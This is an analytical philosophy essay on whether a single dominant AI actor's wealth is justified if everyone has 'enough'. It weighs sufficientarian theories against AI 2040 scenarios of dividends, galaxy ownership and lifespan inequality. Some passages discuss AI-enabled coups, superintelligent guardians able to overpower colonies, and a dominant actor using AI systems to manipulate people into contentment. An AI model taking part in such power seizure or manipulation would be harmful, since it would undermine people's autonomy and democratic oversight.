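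Alexander was half joking, and he said soon afterwards that he had got the tone wrong. In an open thread on Astral Codex Ten, he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious concerns. He says they have more to do with democracy, freedom, inequality and the meaning of life than with poverty, and that the right response is to "fight heroically against them". So he thinks people would probably be well provided for under an oligarchy, but he still wants to prevent one.

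*AI 2040* also combines great wealth for everyone with opposition to concentrated power. In the scenario, AI takes over most office work and the public receives a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the rapid fall in most prices.

The epilogue covers the ownership of space. Alexander reports that the forecasters moved this material out of the main text because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader describes a system in which everyone gets a tradable claim to roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and people who don't care much about space can sell theirs. Another reader mentions rules against slavery and torture.

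Equal claims of this kind could still end up with a few people, since those who were already rich could buy out the others. The reader who described the claims doubted that this would go far, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Frankfurt would not object to the resulting inequality in itself, as long as the sellers still had enough. But the epilogue is a sketch and is not meant as a defence of inequality. One of its authors replied in the discussion that they had wanted to show concretely what a solution might look like, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AIs with good philosophical judgment.

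The strongest conclusion is that one dominant actor is better than several rival powers. If having enough is all that matters, this is true exactly when the chance that everyone ends up with enough is higher under the single actor than under the rivals. Someone who feared that rivals would fight a war might put that chance at 95% under a single actor and 80% under several rivals, while someone who feared a tyrant might reverse the figures. The doctrine does not help to settle which of them is right.

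If the first of the four steps means that AI will make everyone rich whoever controls it, p and q are both 100% and the doctrine gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. To favour a single actor, a defender of the doctrine has to claim that abundance depends on having one, which is much less certain than the claim that AI will make the world rich.

The AI Futures Project firmly disagrees. It thinks a race to superintelligence has a frighteningly high chance of ending in human extinction or global dictatorship. In its preferred future, AI research is public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and rival powers deter each other by threatening to destroy one another's computing hardware. The project guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies continue the race because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.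 If so, they have a reason to prefer one winner to another, but not to think there should be a single winner.

Some of the more comfortable pictures of oligarchy also depend on having several oligarchs. In one future that Scott Alexander imagines on Astral Codex Ten, each plutocrat rules a different planet as an immortal god-king and competes for subjects by offering better living conditions. People can choose among the planets or stay on Earth. A single dominant actor would not have to compete for subjects. In the same essay, Alexander suggests that a stalemate between AI companies might protect democracy, because no group would be strong enough to overthrow the government.

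There are serious arguments for a power that nobody can challenge, but they have little to do with sufficiency. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that settlers in distant star systems with no common authority might waste resources racing to claim territory, create enormous suffering, or set off a physical catastrophe that destroyed everyone else. News of a crime could take millions of years to reach anyone able to punish it. Forethought therefore proposes sending a superintelligent guardian with every colony ship, building on a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement on governing space. Each guardian could overpower its colony, but would enforce only a short list of rules, including respect for property, and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves.

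The case for the guardians would be just as strong if many of the settlers were poor, since it rests on preventing catastrophes. The case also depends on limits that a dominant company or state might not accept. Forethought says that it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the agreed rules, and that no government today should have such surveillance powers. It also warns that if all the guardians were identical, a single flaw could affect every colony.

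*AI 2040* ends with a similar transfer of power on Earth. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, once people are very certain that AIs are trustworthy, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs the final say over the use of nuclear weapons. This is meant to stop any person or group, including the companies that built the AIs, from seizing control. An AI could refuse to take part in a coup, while human governments would go on making ordinary policy.

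## Does inequality stop mattering once everyone has enough?

The defence of a dominant AI actor depends on the negative thesis, that no distributive principle applies among people who all have enough. To test this thesis by itself, suppose everyone is above the threshold, and the dominant actor has vastly more than anyone else but never uses its wealth to coerce others. Those who think this gap is harmless argue that caring about equality leads to absurd conclusions, and that it makes no sense to favour the worse off when everyone's life is going very well.

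### Levelling down

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, compares two outcomes by scoring how well each person's life goes. In the first, everyone scores 9. In the second, half the people score 99 and half score 100. An egalitarian has to count the first as better in one respect because it is perfectly equal, although everyone in it is far worse off. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), called this the levelling-down objection.

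Under universal abundance, people could level down by wrecking the machines. If three people held 12, 12 and 1,000,000, this would leave each of them with 12. The machines' owner would lose almost everything and nobody would gain.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so they too would keep the machines. But they would still see some reason to prefer the outcome where everyone is at 9, and Crisp thinks this counts heavily against them. He suggests that people who find this objection forceful accept what he calls the welfarist restriction, which says that if a feature of an outcome leaves somebody worse off, it can count in that outcome's favour only to the extent that it makes somebody else better off.

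Crisp applies the restriction only to choices that do not affect who will exist. He needs this limit because of a puzzle about future people. If the present generation uses up the world's resources, different couples will meet and different children will be born. Those children will inherit a poorer world, but they can't complain that they would have been better off otherwise, because they would never have existed. Most people still think the waste is wrong. So an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and inequality may be another example. Temkin rejects the restriction in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003).

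Crisp also suspects that the idea of unfairness grew out of envy. An envious child wants another child to lose a toy, and sympathy turns this feeling into a general anger that anyone should do better than anyone else. He offers this as a hypothesis that casts some doubt on fairness. But as Vandamme points out in *Why not More Equality?*, a judgment that comes from a bad attitude can still be correct, so the doubt is small.

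Even if the levelling-down objection succeeds, it has little bearing on who should own what the machines make. It doesn't apply to prioritarians, who see nothing good about everyone being at 9 but would still favour people poorer than the owner. Sharing out the million units also isn't levelling down, since two of the three people would gain enormously.

### Fine wine in Beverly Hills

Crisp therefore needs a separate argument against giving priority to the worse off. He imagines ten people whose lives are going terribly, at level 1, and 15,000 whose lives are going very well, at level 98. He tries prioritarian weights of 100 for moving someone from 1 to 2, 99 for the next step, and so on down to 3 for moving someone from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain of the ten would take each of them from 1 to 51, which is worth 3,775 per person and 37,750 in total. Giving each of the 15,000 an excellent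 chocolate would raise them by one level, which is worth 3 per person and 45,000 in total, so a prioritarian using these weights would give out the chocolates instead of relieving the pain.

One remedy is to let numbers count for less among the well off, so that the hundredth chocolate adds less than the first. Crisp answers with the Beverly Hills case, in which you can give fine wine to either 10 Rich people at level 80 or 10,000 Super-rich people at level 90, raising each recipient by two units. If numbers hardly count at these levels, the wine should go to the Rich. Crisp finds this absurd. He concludes that once people reach a certain level, benefiting the worse off among them no longer matters more. He thinks this holds even if the two groups are the same size.

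The wine example doesn't support Crisp's broader conclusion. With the weights from the chocolate example, the Rich group's gain is worth roughly 400 and the Super-rich group's roughly 200,000, so an ordinary prioritarian already agrees with Crisp about who should get the wine. The absurdity comes from the special rule about numbers. The broader conclusion depends on the version with equal groups, where Crisp only reports how the case seems to him.

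The details of the case may also distort people's reactions. Drawing on Temkin's criticisms, Knight (2021) explains in *Enough is too much* that the labels "Rich" and "Super-rich" suggest money, and two groups with different amounts of money may be equally happy. Readers may also picture the real Beverly Hills, in a world where millions die of poverty, and feel that neither group should be getting wine. Cholewa's paper on the case also finds that its details matter.

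 The paper, *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, works through three more specific versions and proposes two thresholds in place of one.

Knight offers a cleaner test, in which only two people exist. Advantaged, the second most fortunate person who has ever lived, is at 999, and Most Advantaged is at 1,000. Knight thinks there is slightly more reason to help Advantaged. Many readers will have no intuition either way, so he adds that Advantaged is one unit behind only because somebody, now dead, discriminated against her because of her race. If there is a unit to give away, it seems right to give it to her. The philosopher Robert Huseby replies to such cases that one can condemn discrimination without valuing equality. But the result still seems to need correcting, even though the wrongdoer is dead and there is no act left to prevent.

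Crisp gives a reason why priority should run out. Following Adam Smith, he imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in the place of everyone affected. Her compassion gives extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, and it ends once someone has a sufficiently good life. She would still give a flourishing person a painkiller for a headache, but out of ordinary benevolence, which counts a benefit the same whoever receives it.

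The principles a spectator arrives at depend a good deal on the spectator's character. Crisp admits that a "pragmatic" or "tough-minded" spectator would arrive at different ones. A fair-minded spectator might too. If one of three well-fed friends takes nearly all of a shared cake, the other two don't need compassion, but they can still say that he took too much.

Crisp's spectator also cares about what happens above the threshold. Crisp suggests that a utilitarian rule might apply there, so that the greatest total benefit is best. If extra money still improves the lives of people who have plenty, it will usually do more for someone merely comfortable than for someone who owns most of the economy. Money almost certainly does less good as people get more of it across a gap that wide, though Frankfurt doubted that this is always true. If extra money does nothing for anyone with plenty, the owner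 loses nothing by giving it away. Crisp's version of the doctrine therefore gives a dominant actor no reason to keep the wealth, unless sharing it would reduce the total.

### Dividing a windfall

Suppose the threshold for having enough is 100 units. Mei and Tom have 120 each and Olga has 1,000. The three find 900 units that belong to nobody. How should they divide them?

Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, raises this kind of question against Frankfurt. In a passage quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, she objects that he may have shown that it is important for people to have enough, but not that the division of anything further is unimportant. If each unit benefits a person less than the one before, the main views imply the following answers.

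| View | Who should get the 900 units? | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Negative thesis alone | Any division is acceptable | Possibly 120, 120, 1,900 |
| Utilitarianism above the threshold | Mei and Tom, 450 each | 570, 570, 1,000 |
| Prioritarianism | Mei and Tom, 450 each | 570, 570, 1,000 |
| Egalitarianism | Mei and Tom, 450 each | 570, 570, 1,000 |

Under the negative thesis alone, Olga may take everything, and Mei has no grounds for complaint. If Mei asks why, Olga can say that Mei already has enough. But Olga has enough too, so this is no reason for her to have the units instead of Mei. Vandamme warns that people who would benefit from the remaining inequalities may find it too easy to believe that having enough is sufficient for everybody else.

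Burdens raise the same difficulty. Suppose the three owe 30 units for repairs after a flood. They could charge Olga all 30, leaving her with 970, or charge Mei and Tom 15 each, leaving each with 105. Everyone stays above 100 in both cases, so the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer charging Olga. According to Vandamme, the philosopher Liam Shields rejects the thesis partly because it gives no grounds for objecting to policies that demand more from the worse off than from the better off, as long as both have enough.

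Casal also finds it deeply unfair that, even if everyone had enough, some people would be born to wealth, contacts and opportunities while others would inherit almost nothing. She concludes, as Farrelly (2007) summarizes in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

The wealth that AI produces would be at least partly a windfall, because nobody could claim to have earned all of it. Its owners would have risked money and built the systems, but the wealth would also depend on text and images that many people made, on decades of research that taxpayers helped fund, and on the luck of reaching a breakthrough some months before a rival. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves, the owners' contribution shrinks further.

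How to divide this wealth is therefore the main distributive question that abundance raises, and the negative thesis doesn't answer it. The owners might appeal to a different principle, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that people are entitled to what they acquire by fair procedures. Crisp (2003), in a rejoinder to Temkin, allows for desert, since his spectator may feel less compassion for someone who deserves help less. But whether the owners are entitled to their wealth, or deserve it, doesn't depend on whether others have enough, so the doctrine of sufficiency adds nothing to their defence.

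The owners might also say that dividing the windfall would shrink it, because nobody would build the machines for an equal share. This may be true, and a prioritarian would then let Olga keep more. But the owners would have to show how much inequality is needed to get the machines built, which the negative thesis would not require of them.

A defender of the thesis could instead set the threshold at the point where nothing more could improve a person's life in any way that matters for justice. Knight discusses such a view, which the philosopher Lasse Nielsen calls satiable-value sufficientarianism. The 900 units would then be worthless to all three people, so it wouldn't matter who took them. But "enough" would mean as much as could ever do a person any good, which is a far higher standard than contentment.

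### Small gains just below the line

Sufficientarians who give absolute priority to people below the threshold face a different problem. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and many others are at 26. Crisp considers whether to raise the one person to 24 or all the others to 100. His principle favours the one person however many others there are, even though that person still won't have enough. He accepts this because he thinks there is a special reason to help someone who still needs compassion.

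In Knight's version, the threshold for having enough is 100, and two people can have either 200 and 99 or 100 each. A strict sufficientarian chooses 100 each, which leaves one person 100 units worse off so that the other gains one unit. She can't defend this by saying that 100 each is equal, because she doesn't think equality matters, or thinks it matters only after everyone has enough. She would have to make the same choice even if it brought billions of people, rather than one, down from 200 to 100.

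She also gives no weight to what people deserve. In Knight's example, saints work hard at useful jobs and sinners burn down their own houses. She would give the saints 100 and the sinners 200 rather than give the saints 200 and the sinners 99.

Crisp estimates the threshold by saying that eighty years of high-quality life is "plausibly more than enough" for any being. Casal replies that seventy-something years should then be enough, and that everyone could be left to die at that age for the sake of a modest benefit to someone just below the threshold.

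Crisp tries to limit this problem by excluding trivial benefits, so his spectator would not sacrifice a great deal to give someone below the threshold a chocolate. Knight answers that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one may be tiny. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could turn a benefit with almost no weight into one that outweighs any gain above the threshold.

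Widerquist, in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010), thinks Crisp goes wrong by relying on isolated examples, since trivial losses and gains add up to significant ones. There will always be rare diseases and freak accidents. If helping the victims takes absolute priority, a society will have to spend everything above the threshold on harder and harder cases, and nobody will have more than enough.

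Crisp argued for absolute priority because he thought many small gains, like the chocolates, should not outweigh one person's agony. In practice, though, people do make that trade. Knight describes an airport that could safely repair its shabby terminal or build a new one, which would probably lead to a handful of serious injuries among the builders. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year only shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but Knight thinks building it is permissible.

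Strict priority could work for or against a dominant AI actor. Knight compares a world where three people have 200, 200 and 99 with one where they have 300, 100 and 100. If 100 is enough, the strict view favours the second world, although one person has half of what she had in the first and another has three times as much as anybody else. If a single actor could bring the last person up to the threshold and shared ownership would leave her just short, a strict sufficientarian would have to accept the single actor. But as long as any patient had an illness that more research might ease, the same principle would oblige the actor to spend its whole surplus on helping that patient.

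### Softer versions of the doctrine

Most of these problems disappear if sufficientarians make a weaker claim. Knight notes that many now defend a more moderate view than Frankfurt's, in which making sure everyone has enough comes first and other principles apply after that. Under universal abundance, those other principles would govern every remaining question about who gets what, including who gets the windfall.

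According to Vandamme, Shields goes further. He holds that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for everyone. Prioritarians think the reasons to benefit someone weaken smoothly as she becomes better off, but Shields thinks the rate at which they weaken changes abruptly once she has enough. To invent some numbers, suppose the reason to give someone another unit has a weight of 20 when she has nothing, and loses 1 for every 10 units she gains. At a threshold of 100 units its weight is 10, and from there it might lose only 0.01 for every 10 units. Mei, at 120 units, would then have a slightly stronger claim to the next unit than Olga, at 1,000, but both would still have a claim.

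Shields does not say whether the principle that applies above the threshold should be egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian. Vandamme calls this agnosticism and distinguishes it from Frankfurt's indifference. An agnostic leaves open whether inequality among the well off is unjust, while someone who is indifferent has decided that it isn't. Vandamme thinks Shields in effect concedes that there are no good reasons for the negative thesis, the claim that inequality doesn't matter once everyone has enough.

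Vandamme also sees practical reasons to focus on people who lack enough. Their situation is urgent, and voters may accept a guaranteed minimum more readily than equality. He adds that someone might mistakenly think the question of what to do afterwards will never come up, because giving everyone enough will take centuries. If AI gave everyone enough within decades, the question would come up, and neither practical reason would justify ignoring it.

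The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji replaces the single threshold with several. People get less priority as they pass each one, so a person who has enough by a lower standard may still have a stronger claim than someone who has passed a higher one. Knight counts Benbaji among those who reject absolute priority, but also says that he treats inequality above the threshold as irrelevant. Benbaji supports this with a case similar to Beverly Hills, which he admits is "by no means conclusive". Of the softer versions, his keeps most of the negative thesis, since inequality still stops mattering at some point. However, a defender of dominance would have to show that AI would lift everyone past the highest threshold, which is a much bolder claim than that nobody would be poor.

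An additional threshold could also set an upper limit. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether sufficientarians should also be limitarians, who hold that a person can have too much. A dominant AI actor would be the first to exceed any such limit.

Knight himself proposes keeping the threshold but balancing it against other values. How well this works depends on the weights. If a unit below a threshold of 100 is worth 101 and a unit above it is worth 1, two people with 200 and 99 score 20,199, while two people with 100 each score 20,200. The view still implies that it is better to give up 100 units above the threshold to gain one below it. This changes if a unit below the threshold is worth less than 100. Knight accepts that choosing the weights is a burden for the view. The version that interests him most also counts the total benefit, the position of the worse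 off and what people are responsible for. All three would still apply if everyone had enough, and at least the position of the worse off would count against leaving the surplus with one owner.

A sufficientarian can therefore answer the objections only by allowing that some distributive principle applies to people who have enough, or by moving the point at which such principles stop applying. Someone who wants to use the doctrine to excuse a dominant actor's wealth can't accept the first answer, and the second leaves them with much more to prove.

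### What people choose when they don't know their place

Philosophers on both sides rely heavily on their own reactions to examples. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) studied which rule for dividing income people would agree on if they didn't know what they would receive. They ran 98 experiments with groups of five students at four universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

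The students read about four rules and had to pass a test on them. In most versions, they then practised choosing a rule and drew slips of paper that put them in an income class, earning a dollar for every $10,000 of income. After that, each group discussed which rule to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. The groups knew that their rule would determine the distribution of payments and that chance would decide who got which share, but they didn't know what the possible distributions were. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

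Eighty-one groups chose a rule:

| Rule | Groups choosing it |
|---|---|
| Make the lowest income as high as possible | 1 |
| Make the average income as high as possible | 10 |
| Guarantee a minimum, then make the average as high as possible | Roughly three in four |
| Limit the gap between richest and poorest, then make the average as high as possible | The few that remained |

The first rule follows John Rawls, who argued that people choosing without knowing their own position would protect the worst off. The second follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that they would maximise the average. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, only seven failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly told the students to vote after five minutes. To test how much the set-up affected the results, Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried larger differences between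 payments, losses from a $40 credit, and instructions that didn't mention justice.

This is good evidence that people want a guaranteed minimum, which fits the positive thesis. It may also seem to favour the negative thesis, because most groups refused to limit the gap between rich and poor, and one student wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care."

But income above the minimum still matters under the winning rule, which requires the highest possible average. The list also had no rule that guaranteed a minimum and then gave some extra weight to the poorer people above it. The only rule that restricted inequality above the minimum set a fixed limit on the gap, which could mean throwing income away. A student who rejected that rule might still have wanted Mei and Tom to get the windfall. The winning rule doesn't settle how to divide 900 units among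 three people who have enough, because every division gives the same average, and nobody asked the groups how they would divide them.

The students were also deciding what risk to take with their own pay. One objected to a limit on the gap "because that's going to keep us low". Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that people who don't know their own interests have to reason impartially, so their agreement is evidence of what is fair. It is some evidence, but a person can accept a risk of getting less without thinking the result is just. A majority can also be wrong, and if either Rawls or Harsanyi was right, most of the groups were wrong.

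The inequalities were tiny compared with those AI might bring. In the sample problem that introduced the task, the highest income was always less than three times the lowest, and a student had a real chance of drawing it. If one person owned nearly everything in a world of eight billion people, someone who drew a place at random would have about a one in eight billion chance of being the owner. The average income could be immense and still be almost no guide to what she would get.

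## Where should the threshold be set?

A defence of one dominant AI actor needs a threshold that AI could lift everyone above and beyond which inequality no longer matters. A rich economy could easily lift everyone above a low threshold, but few people will believe that inequality above it doesn't matter. That claim is easier to accept if the threshold is high, but even great wealth might not lift everyone that far.

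Some defenders of the negative thesis recognize the first difficulty. In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) set their threshold well above basic needs and say that indifference to inequality is less controversial above that level.

### Subsistence

The best-known measure of subsistence is the World Bank's international poverty line, which is $3.00 per person per day in 2021 prices. It reflects the cost of basic food, clothing and shelter in very poor countries. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars, which allow for price differences between countries. It then took the median, which was Burkina Faso's 2022 line of $3.04, and rounded it to the nearest ten cents. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* also gives lines of $4.20 for lower-middle-income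 countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries.

About 838 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2022. A rich AI economy could lift all of them above that line at very little cost. Three dollars a day is about $1,100 a year, while the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* starts at $25,000, more than 20 times as much before adjusting for price changes.

Hardly anyone thinks that inequality stops mattering at $3.00 a day. The World Bank itself called this line "an extremely low bar" in a statement quoted by Nukta, and said it should not guide countries' domestic policies. Davies (2023) objects in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?* that a subsistence threshold groups together everyone whose survival is secure, as if everything beyond survival were a luxury. With a $3.00 threshold, a family sharing one room on $4 a day each would have no stronger claim to an extra dollar than the owner of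 all the machines.

A higher sum would be more plausible. Ten times the Bank's highest line is $83 a day, or about $30,000 a year, which would be comfortable in most countries. But no single sum is right for everyone, because some people need more money to live equally well. Someone who needs costly equipment for everyday tasks could be worse off on $83 a day than a healthy neighbour on $40.

### Contentment

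Huseby sets two thresholds. People below the lower one urgently need help. According to Davies, Huseby placed it at subsistence in 2010 and at basic needs in 2020. The upper one is contentment with the overall quality of one's life. Contentment would work badly as the only threshold, because everyone who was not content would then count as an urgent case.

In a rich AI economy, almost everyone would be above the lower threshold. The excuse for inequality would then depend on the upper one, so having two thresholds doesn't avoid the dilemma.

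Huseby's version of contentment resembles Frankfurt's, but Huseby adds that a person must be content for good reason, not because someone has manipulated her. This condition would matter a great deal if one actor controlled the AI systems that people learned from and confided in. That actor could make everyone content by giving them more or, perhaps more cheaply, by persuading them to want less.

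Abundance could satisfy many expensive tastes. Davies mentions people who want three or four foreign holidays a year, or a home heated to 30°C. Other tastes can't be satisfied for everyone, such as the wish to be the richest person in the world. Davies thinks nobody has a reason to satisfy someone's wish to be rich enough to wield great power over others. A dominant actor therefore couldn't defend its position by saying it would be discontented with less.

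A threshold is harder to set for goods that people can always use more of, such as computing power or years of healthy life. Someone who wants as much of them as possible may never be content, and it is hard to say whether her discontent is reasonable. Davies suggests giving a stronger claim to people who would find it harder to change what they want. By that test, a collector of rare wines has a weak claim, because he could take up something else. Someone who wants to go on living has a much stronger claim, because few wishes are harder to give up.

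Davies would also replace Huseby's lower threshold with a subjective one, the point at which a person can tolerate her life. People can carry on while finding their burdens crushing, so Davies counts a life as intolerable if it wears someone down emotionally or makes her wonder whether it is worth living. Money could remove many causes of such suffering, including hunger and some kinds of pain, but not grief.

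### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen reject contentment as a measure of having enough. They imagine two societies. In Succeedia, everyone has good opportunities in the central areas of life, such as health, critical thought and respectful social relations. In Squandaria, many people lack these opportunities but get just as much satisfaction from excellent facilities for counting blades of grass. A theory based only on contentment can't explain why Succeedia is better.

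Their alternative is freedom from duress. A person is under duress if she faces pressure in a central area of life that would make it harder for any normal human being to succeed there. She has enough if she has the opportunity to succeed, even if she chooses not to use it. Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortage in another, so someone with wonderful friends but no access to education is still under duress.

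The philosopher Martha Nussbaum also treats capabilities as separate goods that people can't trade off against one another. The bodily and material items on her list include a life of normal length, good health, adequate food and shelter, and safety from assault. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) summarises a longer list by Doyal and Gough, which names two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, and the things people require to meet them. These include clean water, safe work, security in childhood and significant personal relationships.

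Both approaches make it easier to accept inequality in luxuries. Axelsen and Nielsen compare very rich people, who can buy yachts and mansions, with someone who has a decent apartment and reasonable standing. They say that this person can have a successful life and has no claim of justice to more. They suspect that people who still find the comparison troubling are imagining today's world, where wealth also buys political influence, status and better healthcare. They accept that these effects may be hard to remove, and that the poorer person would be under duress if the effects remained. They think that having enough of some goods, such as status and political influence, may require near equality.

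Abundance could supply decent housing, food and most medicine, but it is less certain to give everyone enough. Money can't guarantee close relationships, and some people would still have illnesses or injuries that no treatment could fix. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* raises the problem of untreatable conditions for sufficiency in general.

Some people could never reach a threshold that required autonomy, however rich the world became. Davies points out that people with certain severe cognitive disabilities cannot form long-term plans but can be happy and have loving relationships. Requiring planning wrongly implies that they cannot live well. It also means that AI could not give everyone enough, so the negative thesis would never apply. Davies proposes judging such lives partly by how they feel to the people living them.

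Even with these higher standards, the same dilemma arises for health. Axelsen and Nielsen say that a life expectancy of 55, their figure for Malawi, is plainly not enough, but that nobody is under duress simply because other people's health has been more perfectly enhanced than their own. This seems right if the enhancement prevents a few colds. Suppose instead that it adds 500 healthy years and the dominant actor gives it only to its friends. If "normal" refers to human lives as they are now, everyone else still has enough, but who gets the treatment still seems to matter. If everyone needs the extra 500 years to have enough, abundance has to supply much more.

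The table compares the standards on this point.

| Standard | What counts as enough | Would abundance supply it? | Would someone without the extra 500 years have enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank line | $3.00 a day | Yes, many times over | Yes |
| Huseby's lower threshold | Subsistence or basic needs | Yes, for nearly everyone | Yes |
| Huseby's upper threshold | Contentment for good reason | Not for people whose wants have no limit | Only if she is content without them, for good reason |
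| Axelsen and Nielsen | No serious pressure against success in any central area of life | Much of it, but not close relationships or equal standing | Yes, if a present-day lifespan leaves her free to succeed |
| Nussbaum's bodily and material items | Normal lifespan, health, food, shelter and safety | Mostly, though some illness might remain | Yes, as long as "normal" means today's lifespan |

### If wealth buys years of life

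The tradable claims to space in the epilogue to *AI 2040* raise the same problem on a far larger scale. Some people might end up with one galaxy and others with a thousand, though even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026.

An online reply from July 2026 argues that this inequality is much worse than it sounds. It accepts that extra rooms in a mansion soon stop being worth much, but holds that extra years of life keep their value. Staying alive uses energy, whether a person has a body or runs on a computer, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The owner of one galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.

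The argument depends on a simple relation:

L = E / c

Here E is the usable energy a person owns, c is the energy she needs for each year of life, and L is the number of years she can live. If two people have the same c and one has a thousand times as much E, that person can live a thousand times as long.

The richer owner might not have the same c, however. He might use a thousand times as much energy each year on a larger mind or a great many companions, and then both owners would live equally long. Distance could also reduce the difference in lifespan. If he can't bring fuel home from distant galaxies, most of his thousand galaxies won't extend his life. Copies of him could live in the others, but that would add lives without making any of them longer.

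An owner who wants to live for trillions of years also has to store fuel, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. If stored fuel decays, or if guarding it takes energy, the thousandth galaxy adds fewer years than the first. The reply also acknowledges that a superintelligence might find a way around the second law of thermodynamics, under which usable energy runs down. In that case, the limit might disappear for everyone.

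The argument also assumes that the gap in ownership is permanent. Astral Codex Ten describes a common reason for expecting this. If AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by taking a job or founding a business, and if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so each person's share of the total stays about the same. But equal returns don't stop a government from taxing the rich, or the rich from giving some of their wealth away. The reply treats the free sale of galaxies as a policy choice and proposes forbidding people to sell the resources that determine how long they live, much as many countries ban the sale of organs.

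These doubts weaken the figure of a thousand more than the argument itself. Even a gap of two to one would mean that some people died sooner because they owned less.

Another critic of extreme concentration imagines most people living for 100 billion years when they could have had 10 trillion. Someone who cares only about sufficiency can reply that the shorter life is still long enough. Crisp thought eighty good years were plausibly more than enough for anyone, and 100 billion years is more than a billion times as long. A person could carry out every plan she had ever made and then start on new ones. The critic answers that although both lifespans feel like forever today, the unfairness would feel infuriating when the energy ran out, and compares it to rich people having soldiers take all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter.

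Frankfurt's test gives this answer some support. A person has enough, by this test, if she can't reasonably blame her troubles on having too little money. A billionaire dying of old age today has enough, because no amount of money would save her. If energy could buy more years, the owner of one galaxy could blame her approaching death on owning too little. She would have enough only if she could reasonably be content to die then. Advanced AI could make people immensely rich and still leave some of them without enough, because money would solve problems that it can't solve now.

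But this reading of Frankfurt sets the threshold too high. If nobody who wants another year of life that more resources could buy has enough, then perhaps nobody ever will, and the negative thesis will never apply. Even the owner of a thousand galaxies will run out of energy and can make the same complaint. Anyone who wants to use the thesis must therefore say that some finite lifespan is enough.

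It is hard to say how long that lifespan would be. Davies explains that a threshold seems arbitrary unless crossing it makes a real moral difference, because people just above and just below it are treated very differently. Becoming content with one's life might make such a difference, but living for 1,001 years rather than 1,000 doesn't.

A very long life can be enough in the sense that nobody who has one can call it bad, but a person who has one may still have a claim to more. Suppose the two owners live at the same pace and can use all their energy. When the poorer one has used up her galaxy, the richer one has 999 left. If he gave her one of them, her life would be twice as long and his would be only 0.1 per cent shorter. The negative thesis implies that he has no reason of justice to do this if she has already had enough. That is very hard to accept, even though she has already lived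 so long.

The July reply would still welcome the future in *AI 2040*, and ranks it above at least 95 per cent of the outcomes that seem likely. Someone can prefer a future to most of the alternatives and still think it divides resources unjustly.

### Who decides what is enough?

All these standards leave room for judgment, so someone has to set the threshold. If the dominant actor sets it, that actor judges its own compliance. Suppose it pays everyone the same amount, x, and also chooses the threshold, t. The summed shortfall is zero whenever t is no higher than x. The actor could then halve both x and t and still report that everyone has enough.

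It could also change how it measured what people had. The World Bank's update shows how much this can matter, even when statisticians are trying to be accurate. India's older surveys recorded what households had consumed over the previous 30 days. The newer one covers the last 7 days for perishable items and the last 365 for five infrequent ones, and this method records more consumption. This and other revisions made no one richer or poorer, but they lowered the Bank's estimate of extreme poverty in South Asia in 2022 by 45 million people. Its estimate for the whole world rose by about 125 million, partly because of the higher poverty line.

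People could instead decide for themselves whether they have enough, by saying whether they are content. Their behaviour would also count as evidence. Davies notes that people in severe pain give up things they enjoy, or take painkillers that leave them sluggish. He would ask for stronger evidence when someone who seems to have everything says that life is intolerable.

The main weakness of this method is that people get used to what they have. Davies admits that relying on their attitudes may make unjust inequality look acceptable, because privileged people are used to more. People might also exaggerate how much they need. In Chung's example, giving each of the ten people the average of 8.2 units needed for contentment would leave four of them short. Giving everyone 12, the most that anyone needs, would take 120 units, which is wasteful when resources are scarce but easy to provide in a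 very rich world. Abundance would therefore allow one generous threshold to be set without asking about anyone's tastes, as long as those tastes had some limit.

Experts would use different evidence, such as diets, housing conditions, illness and death rates. Low-income countries typically set their poverty lines by pricing the food people there eat and adding an allowance for other needs. Outsiders can check figures like these without having to know whether an AI has persuaded people to be content. But experts disagree about what to measure. Zameska lists contentment, autonomy and the "conditions of freedom" among the proposals. Shields's principle is that everyone should have enough autonomy, but even a sympathetic critic, Huseby (2017), found it too vague.

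The economist Amartya Sen would leave more to public discussion, which would draw on testimony from people who say they lack something important, objections from others, and votes on the result. Axelsen and Nielsen welcome public scrutiny but insist that majority preference alone does not determine which areas of life are central, since a majority might ignore a minority's needs. Taxpayers in today's democracies may also want a low threshold because they have to pay for it. If a single actor paid for everything, voters would instead be tempted to set the threshold as high as they could, which would give the actor a reason to ignore them.

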